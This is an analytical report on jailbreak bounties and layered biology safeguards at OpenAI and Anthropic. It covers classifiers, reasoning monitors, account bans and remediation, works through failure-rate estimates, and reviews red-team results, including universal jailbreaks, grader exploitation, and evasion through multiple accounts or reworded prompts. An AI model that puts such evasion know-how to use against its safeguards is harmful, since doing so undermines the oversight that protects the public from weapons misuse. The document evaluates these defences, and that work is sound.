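| Layer | Test material | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Hard prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | 0.879 safe | 0.921 safe |
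| Safety training | Filtered sample of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 safe | 0.957 safe |
| Topical classifier | Content representing ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 | Same classifier, not retested |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases chosen by OpenAI | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 | Same monitor, not retested |

The training had improved since o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not rate High in biology. That model scored 0.779 on the red teamers' prompts and 0.905 on the traffic sample.

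OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, accepting more false alarms in return. Out of every 1,000 pieces of biology content, the classifier passes 960 to the monitor and misses 40. Along with those 960, it passes on about 340 pieces that have nothing to do with biology. These false alarms do little harm because the monitor still judges the content before anything happens to it.

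The monitor's mistakes matter more, because a user loses a harmless answer when the monitor flags it. About a third of what it flagged in the test was harmless. Its scores were low partly because the test was hard. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and from successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Biology experts labelled each example by hand.

OpenAI used the same two filters for GPT-5 and did not test them again. That seems reasonable for the classifier, since recognizing biology shouldn't depend on which model wrote the text. It is less obviously reasonable for the monitor, because safe completions should produce more partial answers, which are the most likely to fall near the line between high and low risk.

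### What the scores add up to

OpenAI gave no overall failure rate for ChatGPT agent's layers, but the published scores allow a rough calculation. Take 1,000 of the red teamers' prompts. The model responds safely to 879 and gives 121 unsafe answers. The classifier recognises about 116 of these as biology and misses 5. The monitor then catches 97 of the 116 and misses 19. In total, 24 unsafe answers reach the user:

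0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) = 0.121 × 0.196 = 0.024, or 2.4%

The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives 1.5%.

Neither figure is a real-world rate. The scores come from different tests. OpenAI measured the classifier on ordinary traffic, where few people disguise their subject, so an attacker could probably get past it more than 4% of the time. It measured the monitor on unusually hard cases, so the monitor probably catches more than 84% of typical dangerous answers. The filters also check both the question and the answer, which gives them several chances to react. Since nearly all real users ask for nothing dangerous, the share of all conversations that end in a dangerous answer must be far below 2.4%.

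Multiplying the rates also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the film club member passes off her question about an ending as one about subtitles, the same disguise may get past both the chatbot and a filter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on a set of hard biology cases, the filters caught 87.7% when checking prompts and 89.7% when checking the model's output. If the two checks failed independently, only 1.3% of cases would get past both. The overall recall was 94.8%, so 5.2% got past, about four times as many. (This assumes that "overall" counts a case caught at either point, which would explain why it is higher than both.) The two checks belong to the same system, so they probably miss more of the same cases than the filters and the model's own training do. OpenAI trains the model separately from the filters for this reason.

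The calculation is least useful for predicting what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker looks for prompts that work and reuses them rather than picking prompts at random. On OpenAI's usual biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests and 91.1% of dual-use ones. But it refused only 5.8% of the adversarial biology prompts that OpenAI later used to compare it with GPT-6 Astra. Refusal is a stricter measure, since a harmless partial answer counts as a safe response but not as a refusal, though that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Against prompts like these, almost all of the protection has to come from the filters.

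### The claim and the argument for it

OpenAI made two claims about ChatGPT agent's safeguards and repeated both for GPT-5. The robustness claim is that, with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". In one of the two pathways, a novice gets enough help to obtain or make a known biological threat and use it. In the other, an expert gets help to make, modify and use one. The enforcement claim is that if dangerous help does get through, OpenAI will detect the misuse and respond before severe harm results.

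AI Lab Watch's blog post *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025) notes that ChatGPT agent was the first case in which OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing". OpenAI could previously argue that its models were too weak to be dangerous, but now it had to show that the safeguards worked.

"Cannot" is a strong word, and OpenAI's own argument is more cautious. In the same system card, it acknowledges that someone may discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release. It considers this risk "sufficiently minimized", which is the standard its Preparedness Framework sets. Its reasoning has five premises, the second of which it implies without stating outright:

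1. Causing severe harm with the model would take weeks or months of persistent probing.
2. Only a universal jailbreak would let an attacker keep that up.
3. Universal jailbreaks are hard to discover.
4. People who seek dangerous biological content may lose their accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI may report them to the police.
5. OpenAI expects to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks, and respond to them, through the bug bounty and rapid remediation.

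The first two explain why OpenAI can tolerate single failures. Suppose an attacker's plan has thirty steps and, for illustration, each try has the 2.4% chance of success calculated above. He would need about 1,250 tries to get help with every step. The monitor would block about 120 dangerous answers, and each block could draw OpenAI's attention to his account. With a universal jailbreak that always worked, he would need thirty tries and the monitor would block nothing.

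The other three premises are about limiting how long anyone has such a jailbreak. If an attacker needs a working jailbreak for ten weeks and OpenAI fixes each one after a week, he has to keep finding new ones. So in this argument, safeguards are robust if no known universal jailbreak stays open for long. That is a weaker standard than making severe harm impossible, and meeting it depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI learns about a jailbreak and fixes it.

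The bounty tests whether universal jailbreaks are hard to discover, and it is also one of the ways OpenAI expects to learn about them. OpenAI could therefore cite either result in support of its argument. A win would show that universal jailbreaks are easier to find than OpenAI hoped, but also that its system for learning about them worked. If nobody wins, they may be hard to find, though the bounty won't have shown whether OpenAI would fix one in time. Judging how much a win damages the argument would require knowing how long the participant took to find the jailbreak and how long OpenAI took to fix it.

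### How rapid remediation works

A single team handles jailbreaks and other weaknesses found after release. OpenAI says it may learn of them through the bounty, by monitoring social media and other outside sources, or by searching for jailbreaks among dangerous biology requests in real traffic.

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example submits a prompt that gets all ten questions answered. The team first checks that it can reproduce the result, allowing for variation between runs.

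Then the team confirms that the automated systems missed the attack. It would also want to know at which stage they missed it. If the classifier did not recognise the text as biology, the text never reached the monitor, and the classifier needs fixing. If the monitor checked the answer and let it through, the monitor may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly applied a policy that has a gap.

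After that, OpenAI can patch the filters, change the policy and add the jailbreak to its safety tests. The monitor's test set already included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so OpenAI evidently keeps old attacks for testing. The team also considers whether the model needs retraining. Retraining would take longer, but if OpenAI fixed only the filters, the model would still answer the same prompt if anyone found a new way past them.

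OpenAI says a repair "may" include these steps, so the team can leave some out. It also routinely reviews everything it has found since release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a shorter cycle in which it reproduces a jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. The explicit second test is an improvement on the 2025 list, which had none.

The procedure published with ChatGPT agent sets no deadline for any of this. That is a serious omission, because the argument depends on closing a jailbreak faster than an attacker can use it. If an attack takes weeks or months, as OpenAI says, a repair within two days would be fast enough, but one that waited two months for the next version of the model might not be.

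### Whether the premises hold

#### Weeks or months of probing

OpenAI based the timescale on a detailed study of how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. But an attacker might ask most of their questions in a few days and save the answers. OpenAI's own system card contains some evidence for this concern. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours attacking ChatGPT agent and found that they could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one request more effectively than with earlier models.

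An attacker can't ask every question in advance, though, because he doesn't yet know what will go wrong in the laboratory. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI hypothesizes that he would probably need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". This is more convincing for a novice than for an expert, who can solve many of the problems himself and might need the model for only a few. OpenAI's threat model includes both but does not give the expert a shorter timescale.

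The timescale could also shrink as technology changes. OpenAI promises to revisit its assumptions and names several developments that could alter them, including changes in the number and regulation of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

#### The need for a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak that works on only some questions can still spare an attacker most of the work (see the section on the winning rule). OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6, frequent refusals or bans would still cause the attacker "meaningful friction". That is plausible, but friction only slows an attacker down, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much delay would stop one.

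#### The difficulty of finding one

AI Lab Watch says the "shakiest assumption" in the case is that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. It accepts that OpenAI has shown the training and the monitor to be "moderately robust", citing the 88%, 97% and 84% scores, but points out that sophisticated users may do better than the test prompts did. It also notes that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses outside red teamers found, so the results don't show how hard it would be to find the next one.

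OpenAI's main reply is that the UK AI Security Institute had inside information that a malicious user would lack. That is fair about the attacks the institute found, but it doesn't establish how much longer an outsider would take. At the time of publication, OpenAI had yet to send the institute the repaired system for further testing. The bounty was well suited to filling this gap, since its participants attacked the repaired system and OpenAI has not said that they get any inside information.

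The post rates OpenAI's work as about as good as that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than that of every other AI company. It also treats this kind of misuse as less worrying than other dangers, such as the theft of a model, because misuse seems relatively easy to solve.

#### The threat of a ban

AI Lab Watch doubts that bans will be effective, because people "can just use multiple accounts". OpenAI says it has measures against this but does not describe them. The secrecy is understandable, since a description would help people evade the measures, but outsiders have to trust that they work. OpenAI's enforcement test on red teamers' accounts does not show whether they do, because OpenAI does not report that any banned tester tried to return under a new name.

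Bans are also better at stopping people from developing a jailbreak than from using one. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5 that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI replied that developing it would in practice have triggered numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. But a banned attacker still has his notes. If he finishes the jailbreak before the ban, or gets it from somebody else, he can use it from a new account without the filters detecting it. An enforcement system that relies on the same filters would then have little evidence for banning him.

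GPT-5 also made enforcement harder because it was the first model rated High in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. One developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people, and banning it for one person's conduct would punish the rest. OpenAI therefore introduced the safety identifier, an optional label that developers can use to tell their users apart. If OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests, it recommends using the label and may cut off developers who refuse. It may also hold back answers to flagged users until the monitor has checked them. Without the label, OpenAI may not know whether the developer or a customer sent a suspicious request.

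#### Discovery and repair

OpenAI limits its last premise to "publicly discovered" jailbreaks. Someone who intends to cause harm has good reason to keep a jailbreak private, and a prize is unlikely to persuade them to report it. The bounty can still help if an honest participant independently finds the same weakness, which is more likely for a simple jailbreak than for an obscure one. Otherwise, OpenAI has to find the jailbreak in real traffic after its automated systems have missed it.

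A jailbreak that has been reported and fixed may work again if someone rewords it. The best evidence on this comes from cybersecurity, where OpenAI uses similar layers of safeguards. In an automated search, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the filters on. After further repairs, the model solved none of them under the same attack. The UK AI Security Institute also reported universal jailbreaks in every round of its cyber testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

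These results show that reducing one attack's success rate to zero does not necessarily fix the weakness behind it. They do not apply directly to biology, because cyber requests are harder to separate from legitimate work and the filters caught a smaller share of the hard cases (80.6% overall, compared with 94.8% for biology).

### Which layers the bounty tests

A participant attacks the training, the classifier and the monitor together, in the product ordinary users have. This is a strength because a laboratory test of one layer can miss a failure that appears only when all of them are running. FAR.AI, for example, warned that ChatGPT agent's safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. A participant who got around it would show whether the other layers could make up for the loss.

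OpenAI has not published whether participants are exempt from account bans. If they are exempt, they can fail repeatedly without consequences, and the bounty does not test account enforcement. Their task is then easier than a real attacker's, which makes a lack of winners more reassuring and a win less alarming. If they are not exempt, some may lose their accounts before they make progress, and a lack of winners could mean only that OpenAI recognised and banned people it had invited to take part.

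Whichever is true, the bounty cannot show whether bans stop people who use several accounts. OpenAI knows the participants' names and accepted each of them with an existing account, whereas a malicious user would try to hide their identity.

The bounty also does not test the claim about weeks or months. Participants work from a fixed list of questions and do no lab experiments, so they never have to return to the model with an unexpected problem. They can test how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak and, if they find one, how well OpenAI fixes it.

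### How the argument changed after GPT-5

In April 2026, OpenAI published a much shorter account of its biology safeguards for GPT-5.5, without repeating its earlier argument. It reported that persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but that the monitor had identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The final version blocked every serious jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. This fits the earlier argument, in which the model may fail as long as another layer does not. OpenAI described the bounty in nearly the same words as before.

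In July, OpenAI wrote that for GPT-5.6 it was "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer", and acknowledged that some universal jailbreaks would probably exist for any model. It said it aimed to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. This position is easier to defend than the 2025 claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm. A universal jailbreak found through the bounty would seem to refute the 2025 claim, but its importance under the newer position depends on how much work it took to find.

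The safeguard layers also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. This could help prevent the brief leaks that OpenAI accepted as a risk in ChatGPT agent.

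OpenAI also made account enforcement more gradual. Before banning an account, it can now monitor it more closely, apply stricter filters or restrict its access to biological capabilities. This makes a vaccine developer flagged by mistake less likely to lose her account, but it may also alert an attacker that OpenAI has noticed him.

Finally, OpenAI relied less on people to find universal jailbreaks. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for them automatically before releasing GPT-5.6 and said it would keep searching during deployment. It reported results only for hacking tasks, so the search provides little evidence about biology so far. But a continuous automated search would make OpenAI less dependent on the bounty to learn about new jailbreaks. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the updated versions of Sol and Luna that it released in August.

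With GPT-6 Astra, in September, OpenAI went back to relying more on the model's own training and less on the filters. It could do so because Astra refused nearly all of the adversarial biology prompts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had refused very few.

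## What is known about the results

As of the end of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether anyone won any of the bio bounties. It has published the terms of all four versions, but no figures for participants, submissions or awards, and no description of any fixes it made as a result. The best public evidence on the same safeguards comes from tests that OpenAI arranged before it released each model.

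### What OpenAI has and hasn't published

Timing explains some of the gap. Bounty testing began 12 days after OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent and 40 days after it published the one for GPT-5, so neither card could include results from its own model's bounty. OpenAI had better opportunities later, but when it turned the bounty into a standing programme in July 2026, a year after the first one, it reported nothing about how the earlier versions had gone.

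OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* on 12 September 2025, six weeks after bounty participants had started testing ChatGPT agent. It describes how British and American government testers helped to strengthen OpenAI's products. It also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on the biological safeguards, but does not mention the bounty.

According to the same post, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The center's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The post gives these details without explaining how to repeat the attack. OpenAI could report the bio bounty's results just as briefly, but it has published nothing comparable.

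According to the July 2026 announcement, OpenAI doubled the GPT-5.5 prize after 72 days of testing. This suggests that nobody had won by then, since there would have been no first prize left to raise, but OpenAI may have been offering a new prize.

There could also be a winner unknown to the public, since announcing a win would probably break the NDA. A short mention in a technical document would also be easy to miss, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several recent system cards and updates, including ones for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-6.

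### What the silence can support

How strongly the lack of an announcement suggests that nobody won depends on how likely OpenAI would be to announce a win. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that somebody won at 30%. If OpenAI would announce every win, its silence means there was none. If it would announce half of them, the chance falls to about 18%, and if it would announce none, the chance stays at 30%.

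OpenAI most likely keeps the outcome private whether or not anyone won, in which case its silence is hardly evidence either way. It might disclose a win, since it has published successful attacks by government testers, including one that beat every layer of its safeguards. But it would have at least as much reason to announce that nobody had won, and it doesn't seem to have done that.

Even an official statement that nobody had won would mean little without the number of people who tried. Suppose each participant independently has the same chance p of winning. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. A standard upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

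(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n participants succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 6% for 50 participants and 1% for 300. The approximation is rougher for 10 participants, where it gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of participants, so outsiders can't compute a bound for any of its bounties.

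An upper bound of 6% would not be very reassuring, because if the true rate were 6%, a second group of 50 equally skilled people would have about a 95% chance of including a winner.

The formula also assumes that participants fail independently. If they have all read the same papers and try the same few ideas, 50 people may amount to only ten independent attempts. Counting prompts instead of people makes this worse, because one person can send a thousand variations on a single idea. Someone who gives up after an evening also counts the same as someone who works for a month, so a large n could still represent very little testing.

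### ChatGPT agent before release

OpenAI has published much more about its tests before release than about the bounties, and for most of those tests it says how much work the testers did. The testers were its own contractors, FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, which runs an online platform where people try to break AI models.

| Model | Testers | Effort | Findings | Past every layer? |
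|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 biosafety specialists | Not stated | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds | Not stated |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial weaknesses | No |
| ChatGPT agent | UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds | 7 universal attacks | Worked on early versions |
| GPT-5 | 19 biologists | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, 3 of practical use | No, according to OpenAI |
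| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses, one possible full bypass | Only with much worse answers |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes (0.98%) | None in a sample of 60 |
| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | Repeated rounds from May 2025 | Several jailbreaks of the model itself | One did |

The sixteen specialists tested a version of ChatGPT agent with early filters. Each chose a checklist of dangerous content and tried to get the agent to produce as much of it as possible. They judged 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing. In 25 of those 69, the agent had been too cautious about a harmless request.

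The 16 high-scoring submissions are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many it patched and how many it decided its policy allowed. The specialists may have found mostly real gaps or mostly disagreements about policy. OpenAI also doesn't say whether any of the 16 was universal, although it had asked the testers to look for universal jailbreaks. A submission could combine several conversations on one checklist, which falls far short of one prompt that works on ten questions.

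Despite the three partial weaknesses, FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly.

The UK AI Security Institute's seven universal attacks are the closest match to what the bounty pays for. They show that testers with inside information could find such jailbreaks. The institute began its testing on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI reports that all seven have been patched.

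OpenAI also tested whether people without a background in biology could get dangerous help from the agent. The main group, contractors trained in other sciences, engineering or mathematics, took two 60-minute quizzes on creating known biological threats, one with search engines but no AI model and one with ChatGPT agent available. On one threat, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

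OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect. The scores make a large effect unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. On the first threat, the margins of error include everything from a slight loss to a gain of about 15 percentage points.

### GPT-5 before release

OpenAI ran three campaigns on GPT-5 with its own red teamers. In one, people who had or were pursuing doctorates judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 in 60% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). In another, testers tried to score as high as they could on ten checklists. The two models disclosed similar amounts, though o3 often disclosed slightly more.

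The third campaign most resembled the bounty. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks through the API. About half had extensive experience attacking OpenAI's models this way, and the others knew computational biology. They each worked about 20 hours and shared their discoveries in a chat channel. Together they filed one report for every eight hours of work.

Most of the 46 reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged that only three, or one for every 127 hours, had specific information of practical use in developing a biological weapon. OpenAI adds that the monitor "would have" blocked all three. The testers had worked with a prototype of the monitoring system, so OpenAI is presumably judging what the finished one would have done. A tester blocked by the finished monitor could have tried to disguise the answer, and the campaign doesn't show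 how often that would have worked.

Gray Swan's participants provided by far the largest sample. They attacked ten checklists, and the system blocked them once every four messages on average, which would give account enforcement many chances to detect them. OpenAI sorted their 277 successes into six groups by technique and reviewed ten from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two had been wrongly graded as dangerous.

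OpenAI found no real failure of the monitor in 58 dangerous answers, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 5%. At that rate, about 14 of the 277 successes would have got past the monitor. The upper bound for a single technique is much higher, at 26%, because OpenAI looked at only ten examples of each. This higher bound is more relevant to a universal jailbreak, since an attacker who has one will keep using the same technique.

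FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. It found a possible attack that got past the monitoring system but made the answers much worse. Whether this attack could win the bounty depends on OpenAI's standard for answers, which is unpublished. FAR.AI also found a general technique that got past some layers and could have extracted some information, though OpenAI says using it in practice would have triggered enforcement.

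The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's safety training without making its answers worse, although the monitor flagged the results. It also found the one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it released GPT-5 on 7 August.

The institute's work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the products, fixing how it enforced its policies and retraining parts of its classifiers. Some of the flaws let forbidden content in or out without triggering moderation, which is what a GPT-5 bounty participant would have needed.

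OpenAI says the institute thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. By the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many flags. This implies the institute could still find such attacks, but with more effort. Bounty testing on GPT-5 began four days after OpenAI published this account, so participants faced the strengthened safeguards.

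### The risks OpenAI says remain

OpenAI lists four remaining risks for GPT-5 and considers all of them sufficiently minimised. It says the list includes any weakness from FAR.AI's testing that OpenAI had not yet dealt with, but the entries are too general to identify those weaknesses.

One risk is that experts disagree about which dual-use content is dangerous, so some high-risk material may get through. OpenAI says its policy is more likely to block too much than too little. Another risk is gradual questioning. OpenAI considers this unlikely to work because of its novice test, apparently the 60-minute quiz on ChatGPT agent, but a quiz that short is a weak test of a risk that builds up over many sessions.

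The other two concern access. First, safety depends partly on how well OpenAI vets the customers who get a less restricted version, and on how well those customers protect their access. Second, dangerous requests that come through the API are difficult to trace.

The bounty would leave all four risks largely untested. Participants don't decide what OpenAI's policy should forbid, and the one-prompt rule excludes gradual questioning. Participants also apply with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so they don't test how OpenAI vets special customers or traces API requests.

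### Public claims to have jailbroken GPT-5

Within days of GPT-5's release, people outside OpenAI claimed to have jailbroken it. Even if true, such claims could fall well short of what the bounty required.

A typical jailbreak demonstration would not qualify for the bounties because it shows one forbidden answer to one question, often after several messages of preparation. The subject matters even more. If someone gets GPT-5 to write a convincing phishing email, the model's own training has failed, but the biology filters have not been tested. The email may not even have come from one of the thinking models that the biology safeguards cover.

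A screenshot also can't show whether OpenAI flagged the account, and readers often can't tell whether the answer is correct. Proof that met the bounty's standard would have to include accurate answers to a range of dangerous biology questions, which a responsible researcher wouldn't publish. So a serious failure of the biology safeguards would probably attract less public attention than a trivial jailbreak on another subject.

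### Models released in 2026

For its biology testing of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked the serious jailbreaks it had verified. It didn't say how many such jailbreaks there were, how many people looked for them or for how long, so the result can't be compared with the 380 hours and 46 reports for GPT-5.

OpenAI did report one universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which concerned hacking. The UK AI Security Institute developed it in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked.

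Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch on 9 July. The testers looked for attacks that worked on several examples, in both biology and hacking, but OpenAI doesn't say how many they found in either field. OpenAI used longer tests to decide which attacks were most urgent. Both tests it names are about hacking, so it is unclear how it ranked the biological attacks.

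The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6 were also in cybersecurity. The institute had inside access and often developed them within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI gives no result for biology in its account of this work.

OpenAI published one new biology figure with GPT-5.6. To prepare for more dangerous future models, it wrote four scenarios involving novel biological threats and turned them into six test tasks. When red teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result and says it is still adding scenarios and prompts.

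OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The main biology figure supporting this claim is Astra's 97.3% refusal rate on adversarial prompts. Half of those prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that attacker's style. At a 97.3% refusal rate, an attacker who drew prompts at random from such a set would still have about an even chance of at least one success within 25 tries, without OpenAI's filters.

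OpenAI also tested its models against attackers that adapt over several messages. The attackers had a fixed number of attempts, and a model passed only if it resisted every one. Astra did better than earlier models on this stricter test, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the test concerned biology.

OpenAI also checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing. If a bounty participant has found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI may already be using it in those checks without having publicly disclosed it.

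## Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks on 8 August 2024, eleven months before OpenAI's offer for ChatGPT agent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* described the bounty as an extension of an invitation-only programme that already paid for safety problems in its released models. Testers would now attack safeguards that the company had not yet released.

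### Filters trained on written rules

The safeguards were an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters around Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each entry, and Anthropic makes more of these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. It then trains the filters to tell the two kinds of content apart. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can extend the list and generate more examples without waiting for real attacks.

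One filter checks the user's message. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the answer stops.

### The invited testers of 2024

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It had Claude 3 Opus, one of its own models, score most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. The invitees ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

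Participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

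To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safety training answer each question several times, and listed the important details that kept coming up. Another model then counted how many of those details a participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the first model's average. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

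Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28, mostly because they were invalid or on the wrong subject. None of the remaining 85 passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When the graders asked for about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no single report passed on more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, almost all of it for partial success. (Just under $3,000 went to participants for filling in surveys about their hours.)

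The outcome depended heavily on the choice of questions. More than thirty reports passed the easiest question, but only four passed the hardest. A slightly different set might have produced a winner, or far fewer partial successes.

The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants asked a milder question than the one Anthropic had set, and others elicited very long answers that collected points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues therefore believe that many of the passing answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Participants also spent some of those 4,720 hours working on the grader, so the filters got less than 4,720 hours of testing.

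The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks that much traffic will inevitably stop many jailbreaks, but no company could sell a product like that. The 2024 result showed that filters could hold off a large group of testers, but not that they could do so with a refusal rate users would accept.

The filters accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers. On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training lowered that only to 14%. Adding the first filter lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the second lowered it to 0.5%.

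None of the 183 participants won, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on a participant's chance of success, although participants put in very unequal amounts of work.

### The open demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had filters to block content about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

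Anthropic reports that 13,960 people tried the demonstration. It bases its main figures on the 339 who got past the first question. They had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it.

For five days, nobody cleared all eight levels. On 9 February, Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that one person had done so but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic published its results, which included a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic could have repeated its 2024 claim that nobody had found one.

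Four participants or teams cleared every level. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova did it together with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a second jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two did not meet the criteria for universality. Anthropic gave extra prizes to the two people who had won neither of the advertised prizes, which raised the total to $55,000.

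The borderline case is a real example of how hard it can be to judge a method instead of a fixed text.

#### Why the crowd succeeded

The open crowd's 339 serious participants spent slightly less time than Anthropic's central estimate for the 183 invited testers, so extra time does not explain why the crowd won.

An easier target is a more likely explanation. Anthropic has not said how often the demonstration's filters refused harmless requests, but the chemical-weapons filters that Sharma and colleagues had just described increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. If the demonstration used something similar, its participants faced a far more permissive system than the 2024 prototype. They also had to answer eight questions instead of ten, all in one field, so their jailbreak did not need to work on biology.

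The demonstration also let participants send an answer to an automated grader, adjust the prompt and try again as often as they liked, whereas participants in 2024 could usually resubmit a report only once. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that getting past the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. Someone trying to make a weapon has no such grader and would have to test an answer by following it.

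Chance may also have played a part. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, there would be a 58% probability that none of the 183 invited testers succeeded.

Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and did not use the monitoring it would apply to a real product, which would let it investigate people who repeatedly set off the filters. The grader's faults had little effect. The grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of the results.

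#### What a universal jailbreak was worth

Anthropic estimates that each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50. Even after passing seven questions, the winners took at least three more hours to pass the eighth. A universal jailbreak in this sense may therefore need more work for each new question, so an attacker can't always reuse it unchanged.

The passing answers were also less detailed than an unrestricted model's, scoring on average about 69% as many points across the eight questions. On the second question the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic writes that the unrestricted model scored "consistently much higher". Participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have got by continuing.

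### The May 2025 bounty and Anthropic's safety case

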